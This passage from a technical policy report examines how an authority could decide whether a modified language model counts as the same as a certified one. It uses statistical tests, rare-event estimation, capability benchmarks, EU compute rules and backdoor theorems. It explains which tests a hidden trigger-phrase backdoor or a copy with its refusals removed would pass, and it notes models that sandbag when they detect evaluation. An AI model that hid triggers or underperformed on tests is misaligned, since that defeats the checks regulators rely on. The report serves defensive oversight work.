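| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A program judged the replies, and even a good judge makes mistakes over 10,000 replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, that alone would produce at least one hit for 63% of the requests. The figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes mistakes much less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but some of the hits for the other models may still be false. The comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is still useful, because the two models look identical after one reply but differ by ten points after 10,000.

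### Small differences over long tasks

KL divergence adds up over an answer. If P and Q are the probabilities that the certified model and the candidate give to whole answers, and pₜ and qₜ are their probabilities for the token at step t, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ E[KL(pₜ‖qₜ)],

where E is the average over texts that the certified model writes. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, whose unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural ones.

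If the average difference is 0.001 nats per token, a standard inequality limits the total variation at a typical token to about 0.02. But a model may write 20,000 tokens on a long job, such as repairing a program, and the difference then adds up to 20 nats. The certified model typically gives its own text of that length about 485 million (e²⁰) times the probability that the candidate gives it. If the difference is spread evenly over the tokens, one transcript is almost always enough to tell the two models apart.

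The effect of those 20 nats depends on where they fall. If they are spread over thousands of choices between near-synonyms, they may change nothing important. But suppose the job includes a few decisions about whether to approve a payment, and the certified model approves with probability 0.001 where the candidate approves with probability 0.99. Each of these decisions contributes 4.6 nats. A candidate that differed this much on four of them and matched the certified model exactly everywhere else would average 0.0009 nats per token, and would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.001.

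Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes about 13% of the time.

The chain rule also points to a weakness in the form of the test that needs the least computation. The authority can compare the two models token by token by running the candidate on texts that the certified model has written. The candidate never has to continue from its own choices, so the test does not show what it would do after first departing from the certified model's text. The authority can instead let both models complete tasks and compare the results. This takes far more computation per sample, and the rule of three applies here too, so 100 tasks without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

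Some evidence suggests that the problem is mild in ordinary conversation. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation, and simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments. But they found work that relies on outside tools much harder to reproduce.

### Estimating rare behaviour from few samples

The rule of three applies when the authority samples replies directly from the model it is testing. With importance sampling, the tester estimates how often that model answers a particular request harmfully by drawing replies from a second model that gives harmful answers more readily. To correct for the difference, the tester weights each harmful reply x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write x and q(x) is the probability that the second model would.

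Suppose the original answers harmfully once in 10,000 replies and the second model does so half the time. In 500 replies from the original, the tester would most likely see no harmful ones. In 500 from the second model, about 250 would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate of the original's rate would then be 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct.

Angell and colleagues built such second models from the models they were testing. They report estimating probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct counting needed. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards unfinished replies that look likely to end badly.

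These estimates apply only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 harmless rewordings of each request, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. They could still predict the worst case among new requests from a sample of old ones, but both sets came from the same pool of rewordings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which makes similar predictions, warns that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model.

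Other methods estimate how often a random prompt produces a given output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find prompts that produce the output, so it is at least as hard as searching for them. When the search fails, the estimate can be zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happens for the rarest outputs.

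Parulekar and Liu avoid the search by working with activations, the numbers the network calculates internally, and by breaking one rare event into a chain of common ones. If a tenth of the remaining samples pass each of nine successive thresholds, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion. Their method depends on a fitted model of what normal activations look like, and they too have tested it only on small networks.

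Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a similar chain but need only the model's replies. They estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 write extremely long replies, using as few as 200 queries. Their estimates varied substantially with the source of the random prompts, and they say the figures do not show how common the behaviour is in real use. These limits matter less when comparing a candidate with the certified model, because the authority can run both on the same prompts.

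### Searching for the worst prompt

Instead of averaging, an authority can also look for the prompts on which the two models differ most. It could hire people to probe the candidate, or have a program adjust prompts step by step to widen the gap. This should work well on the unguarded copy, where almost any dangerous request reveals the change. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that such searches turn up some behaviour too rare to matter, and miss other behaviour when they explore the wrong kind of prompt or stop at a prompt that is good but not the best.

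Judging a candidate by its worst prompt also makes the tolerance harder to set. The largest difference over 3,000 prompts usually comes from an accident, such as a near-tie flipped by rounding, so a tolerance wide enough for the 4-bit copy must allow at least one large difference. A proof that covers every prompt would avoid both problems, but current verification tools can handle only networks of a few hundred units.

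### A phrase chosen to be unguessable

Inputs similar to one that triggers an accidental fault tend to trigger it too, or come close. In Dubiński and colleagues' model, for example, questions about a fishing trip and about maritime business brought out the same behaviour. A request that almost draws a harmful answer may draw one after rewording, so a search can find harmful answers by starting from requests that come close.

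An adversary has every reason to choose a trigger phrase that works only when every token is correct. A tester who tried a billion ten-token phrases every second for the age of the universe would cover about one in 10²³ of the 10⁵⁰ possibilities. If nine correct tokens out of ten have no effect on the reply, the tester can't tell from the replies which guesses are close. The chain of thresholds also fails when it relies on replies, because there is no intermediate stage between ordinary and triggered behaviour.

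Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for models that behave well only when they recognise a test. The tester would choose a distribution of prompts that gives every possible input some small probability, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If a single ten-token phrase triggers the catastrophe, that probability could be around 10⁻⁵⁰, but their experiments only went down to 10⁻⁹.

Even a perfect estimate would not help much. It would show that a random user has practically no chance of typing the phrase, but the adversary will type it on purpose as soon as the chip accepts the model. The methods above measure how often something happens under a given pattern of use, and here the adversary chooses both the phrase and when to use it.

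This reasoning assumes that the adversary was careful. A carelessly trained trigger may respond to related phrases, as the fish recipes led to trouble with anything nautical, or may disturb ordinary replies enough to attract attention. The authority also holds both sets of weights and can examine the changed ones. It may well catch some copies that contain triggers, but it cannot assume that the adversary was careless.

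### Theorems about hidden changes

Two results from cryptography limit what any inspection can guarantee. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can be altered so that nobody who can only query the two versions will find, in any feasible time, an input on which they differ. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that whoever trains certain deep networks can keep a hidden way to influence them. Even an inspector with all the weights and unlimited computing power can do barely better than guess whether it is there, and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, only whoever trained the network can exploit it.

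It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. The 2022 theorem covers every classifier, and a language model that always picks the most likely token can be treated as a classifier with one category for each token. But the proof relies on inputs that can change slightly without anyone noticing, such as loan amounts, and even a small change to a sentence is often noticeable. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to language models under further assumptions in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, and call their work purely theoretical.

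The 2026 theorem is stronger but applies to fewer networks. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences by much. Ordinary language models start with a trained table, so the theorem does not cover them. Unlike a trigger phrase, which changes the output, the hidden power makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

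The theorem also concerns tampering during the original training, so it is more relevant to the certified model than to a candidate. If the developer hid something in the model before the authority ran its tests, the approved file would contain it, and every faithful copy would match that file.

These results make it unwise for an authority to treat a set of queries that revealed no trigger as proof that none exists. But none of them shows that a trigger in a real language model is impossible to find.

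### The trigger copy under every output measure

Suppose the trigger copy has no side effects on prompts without the trigger phrase. If the test never includes the phrase, no measure will show a difference beyond the noise floor. The table shows the results if, by extraordinary luck, exactly one test prompt includes it. The copy always gives the same reply to the phrase, and the certified model would give that reply with probability e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

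| Measure | Result with the phrase in one prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | 2,999 of 3,000 prompts agree | Accepted |
| Average total variation | 0.0003 | Accepted |
| Average KL(q‖p) per answer | 0.01 nats | Depends on the tolerance |
| Average MMD | At most 0.0007 | Accepted |
| Rank test | One unusual rank in 100 | Accepted |
| Log-probabilities after "x" | No effect, since the prompt is always "x" | Accepted |
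| Behavioural shift test with ε = 0.05 | The running total can at most double, and has to reach 20 | Almost certainly accepted |
| Count of very surprising answers | At most one, against a tolerance of 5 to 8 in 200 | Accepted unless the count is already at the limit |
| Largest difference on any prompt | Total variation close to 1 | Refused, if the tolerance is below that |

Only the largest difference reliably picks out the copy, and only after someone has guessed the phrase.

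In practice, a copy with a trigger may be easier to refuse, because training the trigger into the weights is likely to shift the model's probabilities on ordinary prompts slightly. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability test might detect that shift, though not the trigger itself. The 4-bit and specialised copies would also fail the test. If the authority widens the tolerance to accept them, the trigger's side effects will probably fall within it too.

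## Having the same capabilities

An output test measures a changed word and a new skill the same way, as differences in probability. An authority worried about weapons or hacking cares mainly about skills, so it could ignore the wording of the answers and accept any candidate that has no dangerous skills that the certified model lacks.

To state the rule exactly, let T be a list of dangerous tasks, and let s(M, t) be the highest success rate that testers can get from model M on task t with a fixed amount of effort and a fixed set of tools. The rule accepts M if

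s(M, t) ≤ s(C, t) + τ for every task t in T.

If the certified model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts and the tolerance τ is 2 percentage points, the candidate may succeed in up to 22%.

A stricter rule would require the two success rates to be within τ of each other. A heavily pruned copy would fail this rule because it is much less capable than the original. Requiring the copy to be no more capable than the original is enough to limit danger. But a hospital that buys a certified model also wants it to work, so the authority might add a requirement of equal scores on a second list of ordinary tasks.

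"No more capable" is an odd definition of sameness because it works in only one direction. The pruned copy could run under the original's certificate, but the original could not run under the pruned copy's. In effect, the rule determines which models a set of tests covers, rather than which models are the same.

### The European Union's rule on similar models

The EU already has a rule of this kind, although developers use it to decide which tests they may skip, and no chip enforces it. The European Commission (2025) describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

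The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Before releasing such a model, a developer has to identify the serious risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. Independent outside evaluators normally take part, and the recommended time for most kinds of test is at least 20 business days.

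Appendix 2 relaxes these duties for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one. The developer then needs no outside evaluators and does not have to publish a summary of its report. The earlier model must first qualify as a "safe reference model", on three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
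2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The chapter presumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has everything that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as a "similarly safe or safer model" on three further conditions:

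1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. On light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

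Both labels apply to one risk at a time, so a model can be similar enough on cyberattack risk and still need full testing for biological weapons risk. The developer must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

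The second condition is a capability test with a small tolerance, and the third adds propensity. An honest developer could not use the exemption for the unguarded copy, because it would know that the refusals were gone. But the third condition covers only known differences, which suits companies that assess their own models and answer to a regulator. Someone who planted a trigger would not mention it. The exemption for models from before July 2025 would also be unsuitable for an approved-model list, because some of those models have never had a full assessment.

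The chapter's glossary deals with versions. One model may have many, "such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes", or with different tools or safeguards. When a developer assesses risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. When it compares two models, "model" means a single version. If a developer made the specialised and unguarded copies itself, they would therefore be versions of the certified model for the first purpose and separate candidates for the second. (Businesses that modify someone else's model face a different test, based on training compute.)

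### How many questions a comparison needs

The chapter does not define "negligible", but some allowance for chance is necessary. Two identical models that sample their tokens rarely get the same score on a long test, and each has about an even chance of scoring higher. A perfect copy required to score no higher than the original on each of ten independent benchmarks would pass about once in a thousand tries.

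Suppose an authority gives the certified model and the modified model 500 questions, and both answer 60% correctly. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 3.1 points. The 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either way. The modified model could therefore still be about 6 points better, even though the scores are equal.

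Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. In what they call a non-inferiority test, they fix a margin in advance and accept the new drug only if the data rule out a larger shortfall. The authority would use the test in reverse and accept a candidate only if the data rule out an advantage of more than τ. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the candidate. The number of questions per model is

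n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / τ²,

where p is the share of questions that both models answer correctly. The 1.645 limits the chance of accepting a candidate that is exactly τ better to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an equally capable candidate an 80% chance of passing. For p = 0.6 and τ = 2 points, n is about 7,400. The candidate then passes if it scores at most 0.7 points above the certified model. With only 500 questions it would have to score 3.1 points below, and an equally capable copy would manage that 16% of the time.

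This formula assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. But a 4-bit copy mostly makes the same mistakes as the original, so the authority can use far fewer questions by giving both models the same ones and counting those that only one model gets right. If w is the share of such questions, w replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula.

| Tolerance | Questions if mistakes are unrelated | Questions if only one model is right on 5% of them |
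|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,200 | 120 |
| 2 points | 7,400 | 770 |
| 1 point | 29,700 | 3,100 |

The figure of 120 is rough because the comparison would depend on about six questions. The savings also require using the same software for both models, because changing the software alone can change a score.

These numbers are for a candidate exactly as capable as the certified model. If the candidate is actually 1 point better and τ is 2 points, the test has to resolve a gap of 1 point instead of 2, which quadruples n. Using several benchmarks also raises n. An equally capable candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent benchmarks passes all of them only 11% of the time. Without pairing, each benchmark would need about 16,000 questions to bring that back to 80%.

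Tests of dangerous skills are far smaller than this, because experts have to write them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) uses several tests, including TroubleshootingBench, which is about laboratory procedures that go wrong. Specialists with doctorates wrote its 156 questions, based on procedures they had carried out themselves. At a score of 60%, the interval for the difference between two models is about 11 points either way. An authority could use the large general benchmarks to show that a copy is no better at science or programming as a whole, but it would have much weaker evidence on the skills it worries about most.

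### Same skills, no refusals

The main objection to a capability test is that it accepts the unguarded copy, which has nearly the same skills as the certified model but differs in propensity. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made such a copy of gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was about to publish. After further training, the copy refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on general benchmarks, such as one of graduate-level science questions, held up.

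Whether such a copy passes depends on how the testers treat refusals. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. A copy that OpenAI had trained further, both to answer and to do well in biology, scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Testers who test both models as they are would conclude that the copy is much more capable. If they first get past both models' refusals, as the definition of s(M, t) requires, most of that gap should disappear and an unguarded copy passes. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological risk, likewise does not treat a refusal as a lack of capability.

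Passing the unguarded copy is a mistake only if the authority relied on the refusals when it approved the original. In that case, the authority should also test refusals and accept a candidate only if it refuses dangerous requests about as often as the certified model. This takes fewer questions than comparing skills, because scores near 100% vary less. If the certified model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, ruling out a drop of more than 2 points takes about 600 requests per model, even without pairing.

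A refusal test has the same limits as any output test, and its result applies only to the copy as it was on the day of the test. The owner could remove the refusals the next day. A chip that enforces the list would treat the altered copy as a new candidate and check it. On any other chip, nothing would stop the altered copy from running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

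### Approving the worst model within reach

The authority could instead give refusals no credit from the start. Let R(C, b) be the set of models that someone could make from C at a cost of at most b. The authority approves C only if the most dangerous model in R(C, b) is acceptable. It then doesn't need to judge the unguarded copy separately, because it has already considered that copy or a more dangerous model.

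In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend this for models with published weights. They assess a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They list four kinds of actor: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the original developer. One capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so ordinary users do not need the skills to do it themselves. The budget b should therefore reflect the best-equipped group likely to share its work.

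The study by Wallace and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to find the worst model an adversary could make. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They took the larger of the two gpt-oss models and used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They compared these versions with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both areas, and with the best open-weight models of mid-2025.

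In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. Most of the gain from retraining came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. Retraining barely helped with hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and every version scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

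Someone else might still produce a more dangerous version of the model than the study did. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and left out many skills, and that some intervals were several points wide. They did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so they probably understate how dangerous those models could become, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. They were also assessing their own employer's product. Their conclusion concerns the state of the field in August 2025, and they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

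Later work has mostly treated the study as a minimum. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. They also want such tests to cover more than fine-tuning, since pruning, quantization, distillation and merging two models can also weaken safeguards. If a 4-bit copy regains unlearned knowledge, a worst-case test that included quantization would find the problem before the authority approved the original. At least one later project, the *Apertus 1.5* family of open models (2026), now does worst-case testing routinely. Its developers make a version of each release candidate with the refusals removed, test it, and give outside evaluators access to it.

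The result depends on the budget, b. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences against harmful fine-tuning, and all of them weakened as training continued. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The authority should therefore assume that the refusals are gone if b is a hundred dollars, and it also has to consider new skills if b is in the millions. The budgets worth considering have an upper limit, because anyone who can afford to build an equally dangerous model without C gains nothing from C.

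The criterion is hard for developers to meet, because a model that is highly capable in biology fails however reliably it refuses. A developer can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can restore a skill that the model never learned. The evidence that this works is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect after roughly halving the share of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous document if someone puts it in the prompt.

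For models that fail, Tse and colleagues suggest limited access instead of refusal. Z.AI limited access to its model GLM-5.3 at first. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, and the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations. An authority could similarly allow some models to run only in data centres that it inspects.

With a worst-case approval, the chip has to establish that a candidate started from C and that nobody spent more than b on changing it, but it no longer has to determine how the candidate behaves.

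### When a low score proves little

The rule compares the highest success rates that testers could reach, but testers observe only the rates they did reach. If the testing is weak, or the model holds back, the observed rate is too low, which is called under-elicitation. If testers under-elicit the certified model, a harmless copy may look more capable than the original and fail. If they under-elicit the candidate, a dangerous copy may pass.

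The first error is likely whenever time has passed between the two tests. Suppose an authority tested the certified model two years ago and now tests a 4-bit copy with better prompts and tools. The copy may score higher even though compression has, if anything, weakened it. The authority should therefore keep the certified weights and test both models with the same new prompts and tools.

Tools can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. *DRYLAB-Bench* measures a biological risk first without tools and then with tools that let the model revise its work. The highest score without tools was 0.52. Across all the models, the risk score rose by 0.048 after one round of revision and by a further 0.068 after more rounds. Weaker models tended to gain more, and a few models scored lower with tools, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose score fell by 0.012. A candidate could therefore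 match the certified model without tools but score higher than it with them.

A statement about what a model can do is incomplete without the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, someone who can try 100 times and recognise a success has a 63% chance of getting one. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-resourced group working in private could realistically make that many attempts, but that the number would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

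A model on an approved list can therefore become more dangerous after approval, even though its file and hash stay the same. The authority can specify the allowed tools and number of attempts in the certificate, but a chip that measures weights does not detect what other software does with the model's answers.

A model may also do badly on tests on purpose. The *Safety & Security Chapter* counts it as deception when a model detects that it is under evaluation and underperforms, and Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The concern is greater for a candidate from an unknown source, because its maker could have trained it to fail anything that looks like an official test. The chapter requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning, to limit both weak testing and deliberate underperformance. They must at least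 match the effort they expect from people who would misuse the model, and give the model the tools it will have in practice. Their test teams should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. An authority could adopt the same standard, but it would then have to fine-tune every candidate before testing it, which is far more work than running the light benchmarks in Appendix 2.

### What makes developers test again

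Companies have to decide which of their own changes call for new tests. Earlier frameworks relied heavily on training compute and required new tests each time it had grown by a fixed multiple. That rule suits a developer building ever larger models, but it would not require new tests for a copy whose refusals have been removed, because removing them takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

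More recent lists are broader. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory must describe and justify the points at which it will run additional lighter tests. It may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute the model uses to answer, or what tools it has. Tse and colleagues call for new tests of the affected parts after any material change in the model's training data, post-training methods, architecture, ability to use tools and act as an agent, or release method.

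These triggers assume that the person applying them knows what has changed, as a developer usually does. An authority that receives a file from a stranger can see a change of architecture, but not what data someone used for fine-tuning. The lists also fit the test copies unevenly. The specialised copy meets Tse and colleagues' first trigger because its fine-tuning used new data. The 4-bit copy doesn't clearly meet any of the five, even though rounding can undo unlearning.

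### What capability tests do to the eight copies

The table's entries are estimates of the results we would expect if the tests had enough questions and the testers put equal effort into every model and got past refusals when measuring skills. No one has run all eight copies through such tests.

| Copy | Equally capable | No more capable | No more capable, and refuses as often |
|---|---|---|---|
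| Re-saved | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Renumbered | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 4-bit | Usually accepted | Accepted, unless rounding restores unlearned knowledge | Usually accepted |
| Pruned | Depends on the share | Accepted | Depends on whether the refusals survive |
| Specialised | Depends on which tasks count | Accepted | Depends on whether the refusals survive |
| Unguarded | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
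| Trigger | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Student | Refused if it is weaker | Accepted, unless it surpasses its teacher | Depends on whether it learned to refuse |

The "no more capable" rule gives honest users room to modify a model. Under it, the specialised copy still counts as the certified model, because legal translation is not a dangerous skill. A copy specialised in chemistry might not count, and a careful authority would want that difference. But an authority that relies on the model's refusals would still have to test the legal copy, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

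This is also the first definition that gives a good reason to accept the student copy, because a capability test puts the smaller network through the same tasks as its teacher. If the testers may fine-tune the models, the comparison also covers what a later owner could teach the student. A worst-case approval of the teacher covers the student only if the authority included distillation among the modifications it considered.

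The trigger copy passes the tests in every column, since neither the skill tests nor the refusal tests contain the secret phrase. Approving the worst model within reach helps if the phrase unlocks misuse by the person running the copy, because the authority has already allowed for an operator who faces no safeguards. It does not help if the phrase turns the model against its users, for instance by making a translation program alter the terms of a contract. Altering the terms takes no more skill than translating them correctly, so any capability limit that allows correct translation also allows the alteration.

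## How the change was made: ancestry and training compute

A worst-case approval depends on which weights a candidate started from and how much training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, went into changing them. A definition of "the same model" can be based on this history alone. It can limit the training compute, require only that the candidate's weights came from the certified model's weights, or accept a candidate if a trustworthy record shows that someone made it by an approved procedure.

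### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. The Act does not specify when a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the business makes a "significant change" to the range of things the model can do, how well it does them, or its systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes it for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

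A significant change is hard to measure, so the Commission adds an "indicative criterion". If K is the compute that trained the original model and U the compute that went into the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

U > K/3.

A modifier who does not know K and cannot estimate it uses a threshold instead, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other model. The Commission generally regards a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10²³. These thresholds are usually lower than the real K, so a developer who publishes K usually lets modifiers use more compute before they reach the limit.

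The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an earlier draft from April 2025 set fixed thresholds of 3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk and 3 × 10²¹ for others.

It is unclear whether a modification that uses little compute can ever be significant. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that compute is not the only thing that could make a change significant. On that reading, removing a model's refusals could count as a significant change in systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, and describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, so removing refusals would practically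 never count. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and counts whatever the provider does to the model afterwards as part of that life. It gives distillation, quantization and merging as examples of why a narrower notion of "model" would be hard to apply. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, confirms that the threshold for creating a new model applies only to other companies. The draft would have applied a threshold to the original provider as well.

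The same unguarded copy can therefore have a different status depending on who made it. Who made it may itself be debatable when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would point to the developer as the maker.

Under EU law, a provider's duties to document a model and manage its risks continue through every update, as long as it counts as the same model. On an approved-model list, an updated version that counts as the same model could run without another test. A broad definition of "the same model" is therefore cautious in EU law but would be lax for an approved-model list.

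The Commission's FAQ still included the one-third rule in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July, and *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of the Omnibus by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the rule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Counting the operations

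For some large language models of the transformer type, those that use all their weights for every token, the Commission's guidelines approximate training compute as

K ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training run, counting repeats. Suppose the certified model is of this type and has 70 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes systemic risk.

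A law firm fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of translated contracts. This takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the firm does not know how much compute the original training used, its limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 800,000 times what it used. Because fine-tuning does not change the number of weights, the limit can also be expressed in tokens.

| Rule | Limit in operations | Tokens needed to reach it |
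|---|---|---|
| One third of the original compute | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 10 trillion |
| Substitute for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |
| Substitute for any other model | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| Lower line in the April 2025 draft | 3 × 10²¹ | 7 billion |

The last two rows show what those limits would mean for a 70-billion-weight model without systemic risk. Every threshold is at least 700 times the firm's 10 million tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

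Someone who merges the weights of several models must include the compute that trained them when estimating the total. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would give 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough for a presumption of systemic risk, even though the merging itself takes almost no compute. But the compute that trained a teacher model does not count toward its student's total. Training a student with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations. That is below the 10²³ at which the Commission would normally regard it as a general-purpose model, however capable its teacher was.

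The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. An error of that size is tolerable because the threshold is hundreds or thousands of times above ordinary use. Successive modifications are harder to assess because, as Orrick notes, the guidelines do not specify whether they are counted together.

### Lines proposed or enacted elsewhere

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest a lower threshold of 15%, based on data on how models improve with training. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and falls roughly as K⁻⁰·¹⁵, where K is training compute. In the data they use, loss varies by about 1% between otherwise similar runs, so they take a 2% fall as the smallest improvement that is clearly real. To lower loss by 2%, compute must grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4%, which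 they round up to 15%.

The 15% line was proposed for reporting rules rather than certification. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Under the proposal, fine-tuning would count only above the 15% line, where it amounts to disguised retraining. Fine-tuning a 10²⁶-operation model that much would cost more than $15 million, so individuals and small organisations would not have to report anything.

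The 15% line has a weakness as a test of whether two models are the same, because it was derived as the point at which additional general training improves average predictions. Fine-tuning on specially chosen data can change particular behaviours with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

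California came close to a legal definition of a copy. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million to train. Its "covered model derivative" included

- an unmodified copy,
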